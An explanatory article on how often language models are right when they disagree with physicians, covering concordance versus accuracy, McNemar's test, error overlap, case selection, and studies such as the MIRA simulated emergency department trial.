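# How often language models are right when they disagree with physicians and other experts

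## What does it mean for a model to be right against an expert?

Large language models can produce a diagnosis from a written account of a patient's symptoms, history and test results. Researchers have compared these diagnoses with the ones physicians reach on the same cases, and in many of these comparisons the model scores higher. But a physician who has both answers has a decision to make only when they differ, so she needs to know how often the model is right in those cases. A score over all cases doesn't measure this. The same applies to any other expert who consults a model.

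KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors*, an NPR news story from 2026, describes a case in which a model disagreed with doctors. A patient with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled to the lungs, improved in hospital and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication was not working. A reasoning model from OpenAI's o1 series, working from the medical records, pointed instead to the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune condition that can lead to inflammation of the heart. Lupus was the right explanation. The researchers were using the records of past patients, and Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients in a New Study* notes that the experiment had no impact on anyone's care.

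The lupus case shows that a model can be right when a medical team is wrong, but not how often this happens. People retell the case because the model was right, and one in which the model wrongly suggested lupus and the team was right would be less likely to make the news. To measure the frequency, researchers have to take a defined set of cases, find every one in which the two answers differ, and establish who was right in each. Even the emergency department study behind the lupus story, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), compared the model with two other physicians who read the same records, not with the teams who had treated the patients.

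### What counts as an answer, and what counts as right

Physicians typically start with a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, usually with the most likely first. A study can count an answer as right only when the top-ranked diagnosis is correct, or whenever the correct diagnosis appears anywhere on the list, and the choice makes a large difference. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview, a model released in September 2024, 143 diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its list included the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of them, and its first suggestion was correct in 52%. Some studies use a standard between these two. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, for example, measured accuracy within the top three diagnoses.

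The disagreement rate also depends on whether a match means the system's top-ranked diagnosis or any diagnosis on its list. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 virtual primary care encounters in which clinicians could see an AI system's list of diagnoses. They chose the top-ranked diagnosis in 60.9% of encounters and some diagnosis from the list in 84.2%. Clinician and system therefore disagreed in 39% of encounters if only the top-ranked diagnosis counts as a match, and in 16% if any listed diagnosis does (both calculated from the published percentages). These figures measure concordance, the rate at which two answers match, rather than accuracy. As the review points out, the clinicians had access to the system's output, so their choices were not an independent check on it.

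To measure accuracy, a study needs a reference standard, the answer it treats as correct. This is easiest to set for a vignette, a written patient case used to test physicians and models, because whoever prepares the case can also prepare the answer. For real patients, someone has to work out the answer. In the emergency department study, two internists independently read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, wrote down a final diagnosis, and settled their differences in person. This seems about as good a standard as records allow, but it is still the opinion of two physicians with hindsight. If they were wrong about a patient, a model that got the diagnosis right would have been marked wrong.

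### One hundred invented cases

Suppose a model and an expert review the same 100 cases. Each gives one answer per case, and each case has one correct answer. Every case then has one of five outcomes, shown below with made-up counts.

| Outcome | Cases | Do the answers differ? | Is exactly one right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | No | No |
| Only the model right | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Only the expert right | 10 | Yes | Yes |
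| Both wrong, same answer | 5 | No | No |
| Both wrong, different answers | 10 | Yes | No |

The model's overall accuracy is 75%, because it and the expert both got 55 cases right and the model alone got another 20 right. The expert's overall accuracy is 65%.

A disagreement is any case in which the model and the expert give different answers. There are 40 here (20 + 10 + 10), and the model is right in 20 of them. Its accuracy in disagreement, the share of disagreements in which it is right, is therefore 50%.

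A one-right case is one in which either the model or the expert is right, but not both. The model is right in 20 of the 30 one-right cases (67%).

The figures 75%, 50% and 67% all describe the same model on the same cases, so it is easy to quote the wrong one. The model is right in 20 of the 40 disagreements, the expert in 10, and neither in the other 10, so the 50% doesn't mean that the model and the expert are equally likely to be right. When neither is right, the diagnosis is wrong whether or not the expert switches to the model's answer. If she has to pick one of the two answers, the 67% is the relevant figure. If she is deciding whether to order another test before treatment, the 50% is more useful, because it means she will be wrong in half of these disagreements even if she sides with the model.

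In the rows where the answers match, the model and the expert are right in 55 of 60 cases, about 92%, so their agreement is fairly reassuring. In the other five cases both are wrong, and comparing their answers would not reveal the error.

The five rows depend on the type of question. If only two answers are possible, such as disease present or absent, two wrong answers cannot differ, so exactly one side is right in every disagreement, and the 50% and the 67% would be a single number. *Operating with Data*, a statistics tutorial for heart surgeons, has an example from Greupner and colleagues, who used both CT and MRI to examine 36 patients for a defect in heart wall movement. The scans gave different results in 14 patients. In each case one scan must have been right and the other wrong, although the counts alone do not show which. If a study instead accepts any list that contains the correct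 diagnosis, a model and a physician can both be right while their top-ranked diagnoses differ, and a reader has to check whether the study counted that as a disagreement.

### Two meanings of "discordant"

Clinical papers tend to call a case discordant, or nonconcordant, when the two answers differ. Statisticians often call a pair of results discordant when one is a success and the other a failure, which is how *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of methods for assessing medical AI, explains the term. In the invented table, 40 cases are discordant in the clinical sense and 30 in the statistical sense, so the model was right in 50% of discordant cases by the first definition and 67% by the second. A paper could also report that the model alone was right in 20% of all 100 cases.

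The statistical usage accompanies McNemar's test, a standard way to check whether two methods differ in accuracy on the same cases. The version in *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* starts from four counts: both right, only A right, only B right, and both wrong. These are enough for the test, but they can't give accuracy in disagreement because the last count combines cases where A and B gave the same wrong answer with cases where they gave different ones. For the invented cases, such a table would show that both were wrong 15 times, but not that their answers differed in 10 of those cases.

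*A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*, a recent study, uses "discordant pairs" in the statistical sense, meaning cases that one system gets right and the other gets wrong. Its tool, SAFE–AI, searches medical records for harmful events such as delays and overdoses. Compared with a plain language model, SAFE–AI alone was right in 34 cases of delay and 40 of overdose, and the plain model alone was right in none. Compared with a second baseline, SAFE–AI had no discordant pairs, so the two systems were right and wrong on the same cases. On a task with many possible answers, two systems could have no discordant pairs and still give different wrong answers on every case they both missed.

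The test also shows how little data some of these comparisons rest on. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* describes an exact form of the test that takes as given the number of cases in which only one method was right. It assumes that the two methods are equally accurate and so treats each of these cases as a fair coin toss. The invented table has 30 such cases, and the model was right in 20 of them. The test ignores the other 70, in which both were right or both were wrong. A fair coin tossed 30 times gives a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 about one time in ten, so a ten-point lead in accuracy over 100 cases would not firmly establish that the model was better.

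### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers give the model and the physicians the same cases, collect their answers separately, and mark both against a reference standard. These results could fill in every row of the table, but many papers publish only each side's total score, which is not enough to work out the middle rows. Marking can be blinded, as in the emergency department study, where the graders did not know which differentials came from a model and, when asked to guess, answered "can't tell" more than 80% of the time.

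The weakness of such tests is that they differ from clinical practice. The model and the physician both get only text, whereas a physician at the bedside would also have images, sounds and the patient's manner to go on, as the researchers emphasised to KIOS. David Reich of Mount Sinai, who was not involved in the work, told KIOS that reaching a tricky final diagnosis does not necessarily reflect real clinical medicine. When the cases have been published, the model's training data may also include the answers. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this and found 79.8% accuracy on journal cases from before o1-preview's training cutoff and 73.5% on later ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A test in which physicians never see the model's answer also cannot show what they would have done with it.

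In adjudicated consultations, researchers collect an AI system's recommendations and the physician's decisions from real visits, then ask other physicians to judge which were better. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, did this at Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic where patients first answer questions in a structured chat. The main advantage is that the cases are the ones physicians actually see, in their usual proportions. The disadvantage is that there is no answer key, so "right" means "better in the opinion of the adjudicators", and ties are common. According to epocrates, which summarised the results for clinicians, the recommendations matched in 56.8% of visits, and the adjudicators gave equal quality scores in 67.9%. In at least 11% of visits, then, the two recommendations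 differed but received equal scores (calculated from those percentages), an outcome that the table of invented cases does not include.

The system and the physician may also have been answering different questions. The system made its recommendation at the start, and the physician decided at the end, after talking to the patient. Zeltzer and colleagues found that physicians were better at adapting to information that changed during the consultation, which is roughly what one would expect, since only the physicians heard it. HCPLive (2025) reported that the adjudicators also knew which recommendation came from the AI, which could have biased their judgment either way.

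The physicians had access to the AI's recommendation, but nobody knows whether they read it. If a physician read it, saw that it was better than her own idea and adopted it, her visit would count as an agreement. The remaining disagreements include both advice that physicians rejected and advice they never read. If physicians mostly adopted the good advice, these disagreements make the system look worse than it was.

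Answer-and-revise studies remove that uncertainty. An expert commits to an answer, sees the model's, and may then revise her own, and the researchers record each step. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* used this design, but it tested an image classifier rather than a language model, so its method is more relevant here than its numbers. Clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, and their first diagnosis differed from the classifier's in 499. They accepted the classifier's diagnosis in 395 of these and rejected it in 104, keeping their own in 90 and choosing a third in 14. The final diagnosis was correct in 379 of the 395 accepted cases and 33 of the 104 rejected ones.

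The classifier was right in 379 of the 395 disagreements (96%) where the clinicians accepted its answer, but they presumably accepted the answers that looked convincing. They rejected its answer in the other 104 of the 499 disagreements. In 33 of these, the clinicians' final diagnosis was correct, so the classifier was wrong. In the remaining 71, their final diagnosis was wrong, and the published counts don't show whether the classifier was right. Assuming one correct label per image, the classifier's accuracy across all 499 disagreements was therefore between 76% (379 correct) and 90% (450 correct). The clinicians' final diagnoses were correct in 412 cases, or 83%. Because that falls within the classifier's range, these counts are not enough to determine whether the clinicians did better by rejecting some answers than they would have by accepting all of them.

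Otology professors accepted the classifier's answer in 66% of their disagreements with it, senior residents in 84% and junior residents in 80%. When they rejected its answer, the professors were right in 11 of 26 cases and the senior residents in 14 of 30. The professors' greater resistance therefore had no clear benefit, though the numbers are too small to conclude much.

Across all the assessments, clinicians changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones after seeing the AI's output. In 33 of the 46, the classifier had given the same correct answer as the clinician. A simple before-and-after tally would therefore have been misleading, because readers would naturally attribute all 46 errors to bad advice.

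## How does overall accuracy translate into accuracy in disagreements?

Papers that compare a model with physicians often publish only the overall accuracy of each. These two figures limit how often the model could have been right when it disagreed with the physicians, sometimes to a range of a few percentage points. Calculating the exact rate also requires knowing how often both were right on the same case and how often both were wrong with different answers.

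### The two formulas

The model's accuracy is *m* and the expert's is *e*. Of all cases, *b* is the share that both get right, and *w* is the share in which both are wrong but give different answers. Each case has one correct answer, as in the invented table, so two right answers always match.

The model is right in a share *m* of cases. The expert is also right in *b* of them, which leaves *m* − *b* in which the model alone is right. By the same subtraction, the expert alone is right in *e* − *b*. The one-right cases are the sum of these, *m* + *e* − 2*b*, and the disagreements are that sum plus *w*. This gives two formulas:

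- model's share of one-right cases = (*m* − *b*) / (*m* + *e* − 2*b*)
- model's accuracy in disagreement = (*m* − *b*) / (*m* + *e* − 2*b* + *w*)

In the invented table, *m* was 0.75, *e* was 0.65, *b* was 0.55 and *w* was 0.10. The formulas give 67% and 50%, the same results as counting.

The two accuracies limit the values that *b* and *w* can take. The share *b* can't exceed the lower accuracy, because the less accurate party must be right in every case that both get right. It also can't be less than *m* + *e* − 1, because the cases that at least one party gets right would then add up to more than 100%. The share *w* lies between zero and the share of cases that both get wrong, which is 1 − *m* − *e* + *b*.

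### A 90% model and a 75% expert

Suppose the model is right in 90% of cases and the expert in 75%. The simplest assumption is that their errors are independent, so the model does equally well on the cases the expert gets right and the cases she gets wrong. Both are then right in 0.90 × 0.75 = 67.5% of cases, only the model is right in 22.5%, and only the expert is right in 7.5%. When exactly one of them is right, it is therefore the model 75% of the time. Both are wrong in the remaining 2.5% of cases. If their answers differ in all of these, the model is right in 69% of disagreements (22.5 / 32.5).

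A model that is wrong in 10% of cases is therefore wrong in about 30% of its disagreements with an expert, even one who is much less accurate. Most of the cases the model gets right are ones the expert also gets right, so they aren't disagreements.

The model's and the expert's errors may not be independent, so the table keeps their accuracies fixed and varies how much their errors overlap, from none (they never get the same case wrong) to complete (the expert gets wrong every case the model gets wrong).

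| Error overlap | Both right | Only model right | Only expert right | Both wrong | Model's share of one-right cases | Model's accuracy in disagreement if all shared failures differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 71% | 71% |
| Independent errors | 67.5% | 22.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 75% | 69% |
| More than independent | 70% | 20% | 5% | 5% | 80% | 67% |
| Complete | 75% | 15% | 0% | 10% | 100% | 60% |

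So the two accuracies alone place the model's share of the cases where exactly one party is right between 71% and 100%. Going from no error overlap to complete overlap lowers the "only model right" figure from 25% to 15% and the "only expert right" figure from 10% to 0%. The model's share rises because both figures fall while the gap between them stays at *m* − *e*, which is 15 points in every row. Greater error overlap therefore increases the share of whichever party is more accurate.

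The share of one-right cases in which the model is right can be calculated from the two overall accuracies and *D*, the share of all cases that are one-right. It equals ½ + (*m* − *e*) / (2*D*).

The last column falls as overlap rises because the model and the expert are both wrong on more cases. When they give different wrong answers, the case counts as a disagreement in which the model is wrong. The true accuracy in disagreements lies between the last two columns, depending on how often the wrong answers match.

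### Equal partners and better specialists

If a model and an expert are both 95% accurate, *m* − *b* and *e* − *b* are equal, so they split their one-right cases evenly, and overlap affects only how many such cases there are. According to *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, two observers who are each 95% accurate and make independent errors are both right or both wrong 90.5% of the time. That leaves 95 one-right cases in every 1,000, about 47 or 48 for each side. An expert who is as accurate as the model therefore has no reason to defer to it on the basis of its accuracy alone, because each is equally likely to be right when they disagree.

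Against a specialist who is right 98% of the time, the same model does worse. If their errors are independent, then out of 1,000 cases, only the model is right in 19 and only the specialist is right in 49, so the model is right in 28% of the cases where exactly one of them is. If the two never erred on the same case, the split would be 20 to 50, which raises the model's share only to 29%. More overlap in their errors would lower it, reaching 0% if the model also missed everything the specialist missed. Whether the specialist should ignore a warning that is right 28% of the time depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

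The formula should use the accuracy of the person who disagrees with the model. An average over many physicians can be misleading when the model disagrees with a specialist or with a panel that votes.

### How much do errors overlap?

Models and physicians probably share more errors than they would if their errors were independent. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 software engineering experiment that ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than independence predicted. Such shared failures are expected if some inputs are harder than others, because even very different designs then fail on the same ones. An ambiguous case may likewise lead both a physician and a model to err. A model trained on medical writing may also have learned the habits of thought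 that mislead physicians.

Overlap also depends on who answers first. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which the model's list included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when the model answered second, and in 3% when it answered first. The analysis was post hoc and covered 58 sampled cases, but the difference is very large.

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared physicians with models available by mid-2024 on 2,133 vignettes. The models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled the physicians' errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes the errors of humans and AI as systematically different. A physician and a model could still fail on the same vignettes more often than chance would produce, though less often than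 two models do.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives a standard measure of how much two observers' errors overlap, developed for image classifiers. If two observers with accuracies *m* and *e* made independent errors, they would be both right or both wrong at a rate of *me* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *e*). Error consistency is the observed rate minus this expected rate, divided by one minus the expected rate. It is zero when the errors are independent and one when the two observers fail on exactly the same cases. It also equals the fraction by which the number of cases where exactly one observer is right falls short of the number expected under independence.

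Three studies outside medicine report enough data to compare the prediction with the actual result. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared Anthropic's Sonnet with groups of three non-expert raters on 3,957 items from tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, made a similar comparison with GPT-5-mini on questions of knowledge, factuality, long reading and deception. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares a fine-tuned pair of models, GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the majority vote of 48 senior experts on 89 research pitches in management.

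| Study | Model's accuracy | Humans' accuracy | One-right cases: predicted, observed | Model's share of them: predicted, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 65.3% | 62.5% | 46%, 28% | 53%, 55% |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 49.9% | 50%, 37% | 69%, 76% |
| *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* | 62.9% | 41.6% | 52%, 51% | 70%, 71% |

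The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, and the prediction assumes that the model's errors are independent of the humans' errors. For Xu and colleagues, the calculations also assume that the published 8.9% of items that only the humans got right comes from the same test items as the accuracies.

Errors overlapped clearly in the first two studies and hardly at all in the one with experts. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also found overlap in forecasting, where the errors of people and language models were positively correlated, quite strongly on one set of questions and more modestly on another. Prompts that told the model to correct for human errors or to reason differently mostly failed to reverse this correlation. Assuming that errors are independent is therefore a useful first guess, but it probably underestimates the overlap in most settings.

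The guess about overlap can have little effect on the model's share of one-right cases. In the study by Shi and colleagues, overlap removed well over a third of the expected one-right cases but changed the model's share of them by only two points, because the two accuracies were so close. Amoei and colleagues work through an invented audit of 1,000 patients in which the model alone is wrong in 6.0% of cases, the clinician alone in 8.0%, and both in 1.5%. They are both wrong about twice as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The model is right in 57% of one-right cases, compared with 56% if errors were independent (both calculated here).

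Shared failures are a bigger problem for accuracy in disagreement. In the Shi data, both sides were wrong on 22% of items. The model was right in 55% of disagreements if their wrong answers always matched, and in 31% if they never did. On hard tasks with many possible answers, a study needs to report *w* to avoid leaving a range this wide.

### Small counts and McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the one-right cases, because every other case affects both scores equally. If *x* is the number of cases that only the model got right and *y* the number that only the expert got right, the large-sample form of the test calculates

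*z* = (*x* − *y*) / √(*x* + *y*)

By convention, a *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as evidence of a real difference. The invented table's split of 20 to 10 gives *z* = (20 − 10) / √(20 + 10) = 1.83, which falls just short.

With small counts, whether a difference is statistically significant can depend on which version of the test is used. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* gives an example of 21 children tested for a lung problem before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven changed in one direction and one in the other. The formula above gives a *p*-value of 0.034, while the exact form, which treats each change as a coin toss, gives 0.070. The paper recommends a compromise called the mid-*p* test, which gives 0.039, because the exact form too often misses real differences.

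A comparison with few cases where only one side is right can be inconclusive even when the total number of cases is larger. *PriorProof* (2026) compares a measure of novelty in mathematical proofs with a language model on 76 pairs of proofs. The model alone was right on 15 pairs and the measure alone on 8, a ratio of nearly two to one, but the exact test gives *p* = 0.21.

A physician weighing a model's dissent needs the share itself as well as a verdict on which side is better, and small counts leave it very uncertain. These are 95% intervals by a standard method, calculated here:

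| Comparison | Only model right | Only other side right | Model's share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PriorProof* | 15 | 8 | 65% | 45% to 81% |
| Invented table | 20 | 10 | 67% | 49% to 81% |
| Management pitches | 32 | 13 | 71% | 57% to 82% |

When the cases in which only one party is right split almost evenly between the two, it takes nearly 100 of them to estimate either party's share to within ten points. If both parties are 95% accurate and their errors are independent, getting that many takes about 1,000 cases in total. The 311 cases that *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* gave to each of its groups of physicians would yield only about 30 at those accuracies. Some papers don't print the split but do report Cohen's *g*, which *Chapter 24 Comparing Proportions/Rates using Two Paired Samples* explains is the larger side's share of these cases minus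 0.5. For example, a split of 16 to 2 gives a *g* of 0.389, which means that the larger side's share is 89%.

Overlap in errors is even harder to estimate, because shared errors are rare when both the experts and the model are accurate. Amoei and colleagues propose that a hospital reject a model if shared errors occur at more than 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. At the error rates in their example, a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. As far as they know, no hospital has published the four counts for its own unaided clinicians and a fixed model.

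Overlap in errors also affects how many patients a study needs. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* (Stark, Hesse and colleagues, 2022) discusses a trial that compares two scans for pancreatic cancer. Among patients with cancer, the planners expected CT alone to detect 81%, combined PET and CT to detect 90%, and the two scans to give different results in 9%. Since the detection rates also differ by 9 points, this assumes that CT never finds a cancer that the combined scan misses. Under that assumption, the trial needs 74 patients with cancer. If the errors were independent, the results would differ in 25% of these patients, and the same formula would require 314 (calculated here).

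All these calculations treat cases as independent. If 20 physicians answer the same vignette and the model gets it wrong, that one error can produce 20 disagreements, and an interval calculated as if they were independent will be too narrow.

### Which cases end up in the sample

The formulas describe the cases a study used. A physician who consults a model only when she is unsure will use it on different cases, and the model's accuracy in disagreements may also be different for those cases.

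Suppose the same 90% model and 75% expert judge 1,000 cases, of which 800 are routine and 200 are hard. The model is right on 95% of the routine cases and 70% of the hard ones, while the expert is right on 80% and 55%. Within each group of cases, their errors are independent.

| | Routine cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 608 | 77 | 685 |
| Only model right | 152 | 63 | 215 |
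| Only expert right | 32 | 33 | 65 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 27 | 35 |
| Model's share of one-right cases | 83% | 66% | 77% |
| Model's accuracy in disagreement if all shared failures differ | 79% | 51% | 68% |

The model leads by 15 points in both groups, but its accuracy in disagreements drops from 79% on routine cases to 51% on hard ones. A physician who read that the model was right in 68% of disagreements, but consulted it only on hard cases, would trust it too much. With other numbers, she could trust it too little, for example if the cases she found hard were outside her specialty and easy for the model. The last column also shows that differences in difficulty make shared errors more common. Both parties are wrong in 35 of the 1,000 cases, compared with the 25 expected if their errors were independent across all cases, even though their errors are independent within each group.

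Researchers also select cases, often for good reasons. Shi and colleagues wanted tasks to which both people and models could contribute, so they kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. Their 55% figure therefore describes tasks chosen to be difficult for models. Xu and colleagues left a set of 180 factual questions out of their main comparison because GPT-5-mini scored 98.3% on it. The human groups scored 81.7%, so the model missed 3 questions and the humans missed 33. In cases where only one side was right, the model was right between 92% and 100% of the time, depending on how many questions both missed (calculated here). Including those questions would have raised the model's overall share of such cases.

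In the same study, the model's accuracy fell to 37.7% and the humans' to 28.4% on a subset of questions where the model was least confident. If their errors were independent, the model would be the one who was right in 60% of the cases where only one of them was, compared with 69% on the full test set.

A collection of known misdiagnoses is the extreme case, because the expert is wrong about every patient in it. Whenever only one of the two is right, it must be the model, even if the model is poor. In the table above, the expert misdiagnosed 250 patients and the model was right about 215 of them, or 86%. This percentage is useful because it is the share of the expert's errors that the model would catch, (*m* − *b*) / (1 − *e*). But the collection leaves out the 65 patients whom only the expert diagnosed correctly, and without them nobody can calculate how often the model is right when the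 two disagree.

According to ScienceBlog's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Medical Diagnoses*, the models that Zöller and colleagues tested were right in 31% to 51% of the cases in which the humans failed completely. This range leaves out every case in which a physician was right, so it doesn't show whether the models were wrong in about half or more of their disagreements with physicians.

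## How often was the model right in diagnostic tests with a known answer?

The most direct measurement comes from a simulated emergency department. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (*Nature*, June 2026) tested MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) on 311 cases built from real hospital records. MIRA is an AI agent, a language model that works through a task in steps and uses software tools. It diagnosed 87.8% of the cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians who diagnosed the same cases between them.

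According to the supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, MIRA alone was right in 48 cases and the physicians alone in 18. MIRA was therefore right in 73% of the cases where only one was right (95% interval 61% to 82%, calculated here). Both were right in another 225 cases and both were wrong in the remaining 20. If their wrong answers matched in all 20, MIRA was right in 73% of disagreements and the physicians in 27%. If their wrong answers differed in all 20, MIRA was right in 56% (48 of 86) and the physicians in 21%.

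MIRA and the physicians could each have caught some of the other's errors. The physicians made 68 errors, and MIRA had the right answer in 48 of those cases (71%). MIRA made 38 errors, and the physicians had the right answer in 18 of those cases (47%).

### How the simulation worked

Each case opened with the complaint the real patient had reported on arrival. MIRA then questioned a simulated patient, a second language model that answered only from the history in the real patient's record. MIRA could also order a physical examination, blood tests, cultures and scans. The software returned the hospital's own early results, or a note that none existed. MIRA ended each case by admitting the patient with a diagnosis. It ran on two OpenAI models, o1-preview for planning and GPT-4o for everything else, so the results describe models from 2024.

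The physicians questioned the same simulated patients as MIRA and could order the same tests, using a screen designed to resemble hospital software. They worked at a German university hospital and had 7 to 11 years of practice. Each took about a quarter of the cases, so every case has one physician's answer to compare with MIRA's.

The researchers also gave the 311 cases to two board-certified specialists and four residents (physicians still in specialist training). One resident had only just passed the licensing exam. All the patients had one of eight diseases.

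| Disease | Cases | Board-certified group: only MIRA right, only physician right | Mixed group: only MIRA right, only physician right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary tract infection | 45 | 11, 4 | 8, 1 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 45 | 3, 2 | 4, 2 |
| Cholecystitis (inflamed gallbladder) | 45 | 4, 2 | 10, 3 |
| Diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the colon) | 44 | 6, 3 | 7, 2 |
| Appendicitis | 43 | 5, 0 | 8, 0 |
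| Pancreatitis | 42 | 8, 1 | 15, 1 |
| Pneumonia | 26 | 8, 3 | 8, 2 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 21 | 3, 3 | 4, 3 |
| All | 311 | 48, 18 | 64, 14 |

Most of these rows have too few cases to interpret separately. After correction for testing eight diseases, none of the differences from the board-certified physicians is statistically significant, and only the pancreatitis difference is significant for the mixed group. Still, MIRA did at least as well as the physicians on every disease. The closest result was for pancreatic cancer, where MIRA and the board-certified physicians split three to three. Many of those patients had already had scans or biopsies elsewhere, and both MIRA and the physicians could look up the results, so there was probably less left to work out.

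Against the mixed group, MIRA was right in 82% of the cases where exactly one side was right (interval 72% to 89%) and in 63% to 82% of disagreements. The counts imply that this group was right in 71.7% of cases, while the paper reports 71.1%, a difference of about two cases. MIRA's accuracy on these cases was the same in both comparisons, so the rise from 73% to 82% reflects the physicians' lower accuracy and which cases they got wrong. A resident would have had more reason to defer to MIRA than a specialist would.

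MIRA's errors also overlapped with the physicians'. If the errors had been independent, MIRA and the board-certified physicians would both have been wrong in about 8 cases, not 20. Only one of them would have been right in 89 cases instead of 66, and MIRA would have been right in 67% of those 89. Cases where only one was right were 26% fewer than independent errors would produce for the board-certified physicians, and 25% fewer for the mixed group (all calculated here). These percentages give a rough idea of the overlap to expect in studies that report only overall accuracy.

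MIRA's results for ordering tests in the same cases were mixed. The researchers counted how many of the hospital's original tests MIRA and the board-certified physicians each failed to order. For blood tests, MIRA missed fewer in 251 cases and the physicians in 45. For scans, MIRA missed fewer in 22 cases and the physicians in 46, so MIRA did better in only 32% of the cases that weren't ties. The physicians ordered more scans, which makes it easier to miss fewer, and the hospital's choices weren't necessarily the best ones. But a physician who knew only the 73% figure for diagnosis could easily have trusted MIRA too much on which scan to order.

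### What the referees questioned

According to the *Peer Review File* published by *Nature*, the first version of the paper compared MIRA only with the mixed group, so 82% was the only figure available. The referees objected that four residents and two specialists do not represent the physicians who usually manage such patients, and the researchers then recruited the four board-certified physicians. One referee had asked specifically for emergency medicine specialists, but emergency medicine is not a separate specialty in Germany.

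The referees also questioned the reference standard. A discharge diagnosis can draw on information that arrived after the first hours in the emergency department, so a physician could be marked wrong for a reasonable early diagnosis. In response to such concerns, the researchers cite a check in which a board-certified physician reviewed the data for 90 randomly chosen cases and confirmed the recorded diagnosis in all of them. So the simulation probably contained enough information to reach the answer, at least for someone who asked for all of it.

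How the researchers chose cases matters more for interpreting the 73%. They kept only patients whose admission diagnosis in the emergency department matched their diagnosis at discharge, so the doctors who treated these patients had been broadly right from the start. However good MIRA was, it could hardly ever have been right where those doctors were wrong. The board-certified physicians in the simulation nevertheless missed 22% of the same cases. Some of those misses may be due to the format. One referee said the task was optimised for an AI agent rather than a human, and physicians in a real emergency department can see and examine the patient.

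The selection also removed patients whose first diagnosis was wrong, for whom a second opinion could be especially valuable. MIRA's accuracy on these patients is unknown. The referees similarly objected that the dataset left out ambiguous cases. The researchers replied that their manual review had excluded only 26 cases, all because essential information was missing from the record. That reply doesn't address the earlier requirement that the two diagnoses correspond.

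A model based on GPT-4o decided whether each diagnosis was correct, and a referee worried that it would favour answers phrased like its own. A physician re-marked 200 answers without knowing which were MIRA's, and agreed with the automated judge on 96.5%. Most of their disagreements were about how specific a diagnosis had to be, such as whether "possible lung infection or tumor progression" counts as pneumonia. In 37 cases he marked both MIRA's answer and a physician's, and he found no sign of favouritism, though a sample that small could have revealed only a large bias. Even without favouritism, the error rate is a concern. If he and the judge differed at the same rate on all 622 answers, they would disagree on about 22, compared with only 66 cases where just one of MIRA and the physician was right (calculated here).

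One referee called the simulated patient a "perfect historian" because it drew on a discharge summary, written afterwards with the story already in order. The researchers correctly answer that MIRA and the physicians faced the same patient, but a tidy written history may help a language model more than a physician who is used to noticing how a patient looks and speaks.

The same referee noted that MIRA ordered far more tests. It requested 51.1% of the blood tests in the original records, while the board-certified physicians requested 28.3%. In some of the 48 cases that only MIRA got right, it may simply have had a result that the physician never requested. In practice, a physician using such a system could check that result before deciding which diagnosis to accept, so these disagreements would be easier to settle than those in the study.

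GPT-4o's training data may have included the patient records, which come from a research database called MIMIC-IV. The researchers think this is unlikely because users have to register for access, but they can't rule it out, so they suggest treating the reported accuracy as a possible upper bound.

### Emergency patients in Boston

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), the emergency department study behind the lupus story, has now been peer reviewed and was published in *Science* in April 2026. It gave OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, and two attending (fully qualified) physicians the same records of 76 randomly selected patients. The patients were from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the hospital MIRA's cases also come from. The model and the physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three stages, with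 more information available at each stage. A list counted as right if it contained the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

The results give the accuracy of o1 and of the physicians but do not compare their answers case by case. For cases where only o1 or only the physician was right, the last column therefore shows the lowest possible share that o1 got right, calculated from the accuracies.

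| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | o1's lowest possible share against physician 1, physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% | 58%, 60% |
| Assessment by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% | 58%, 63% |
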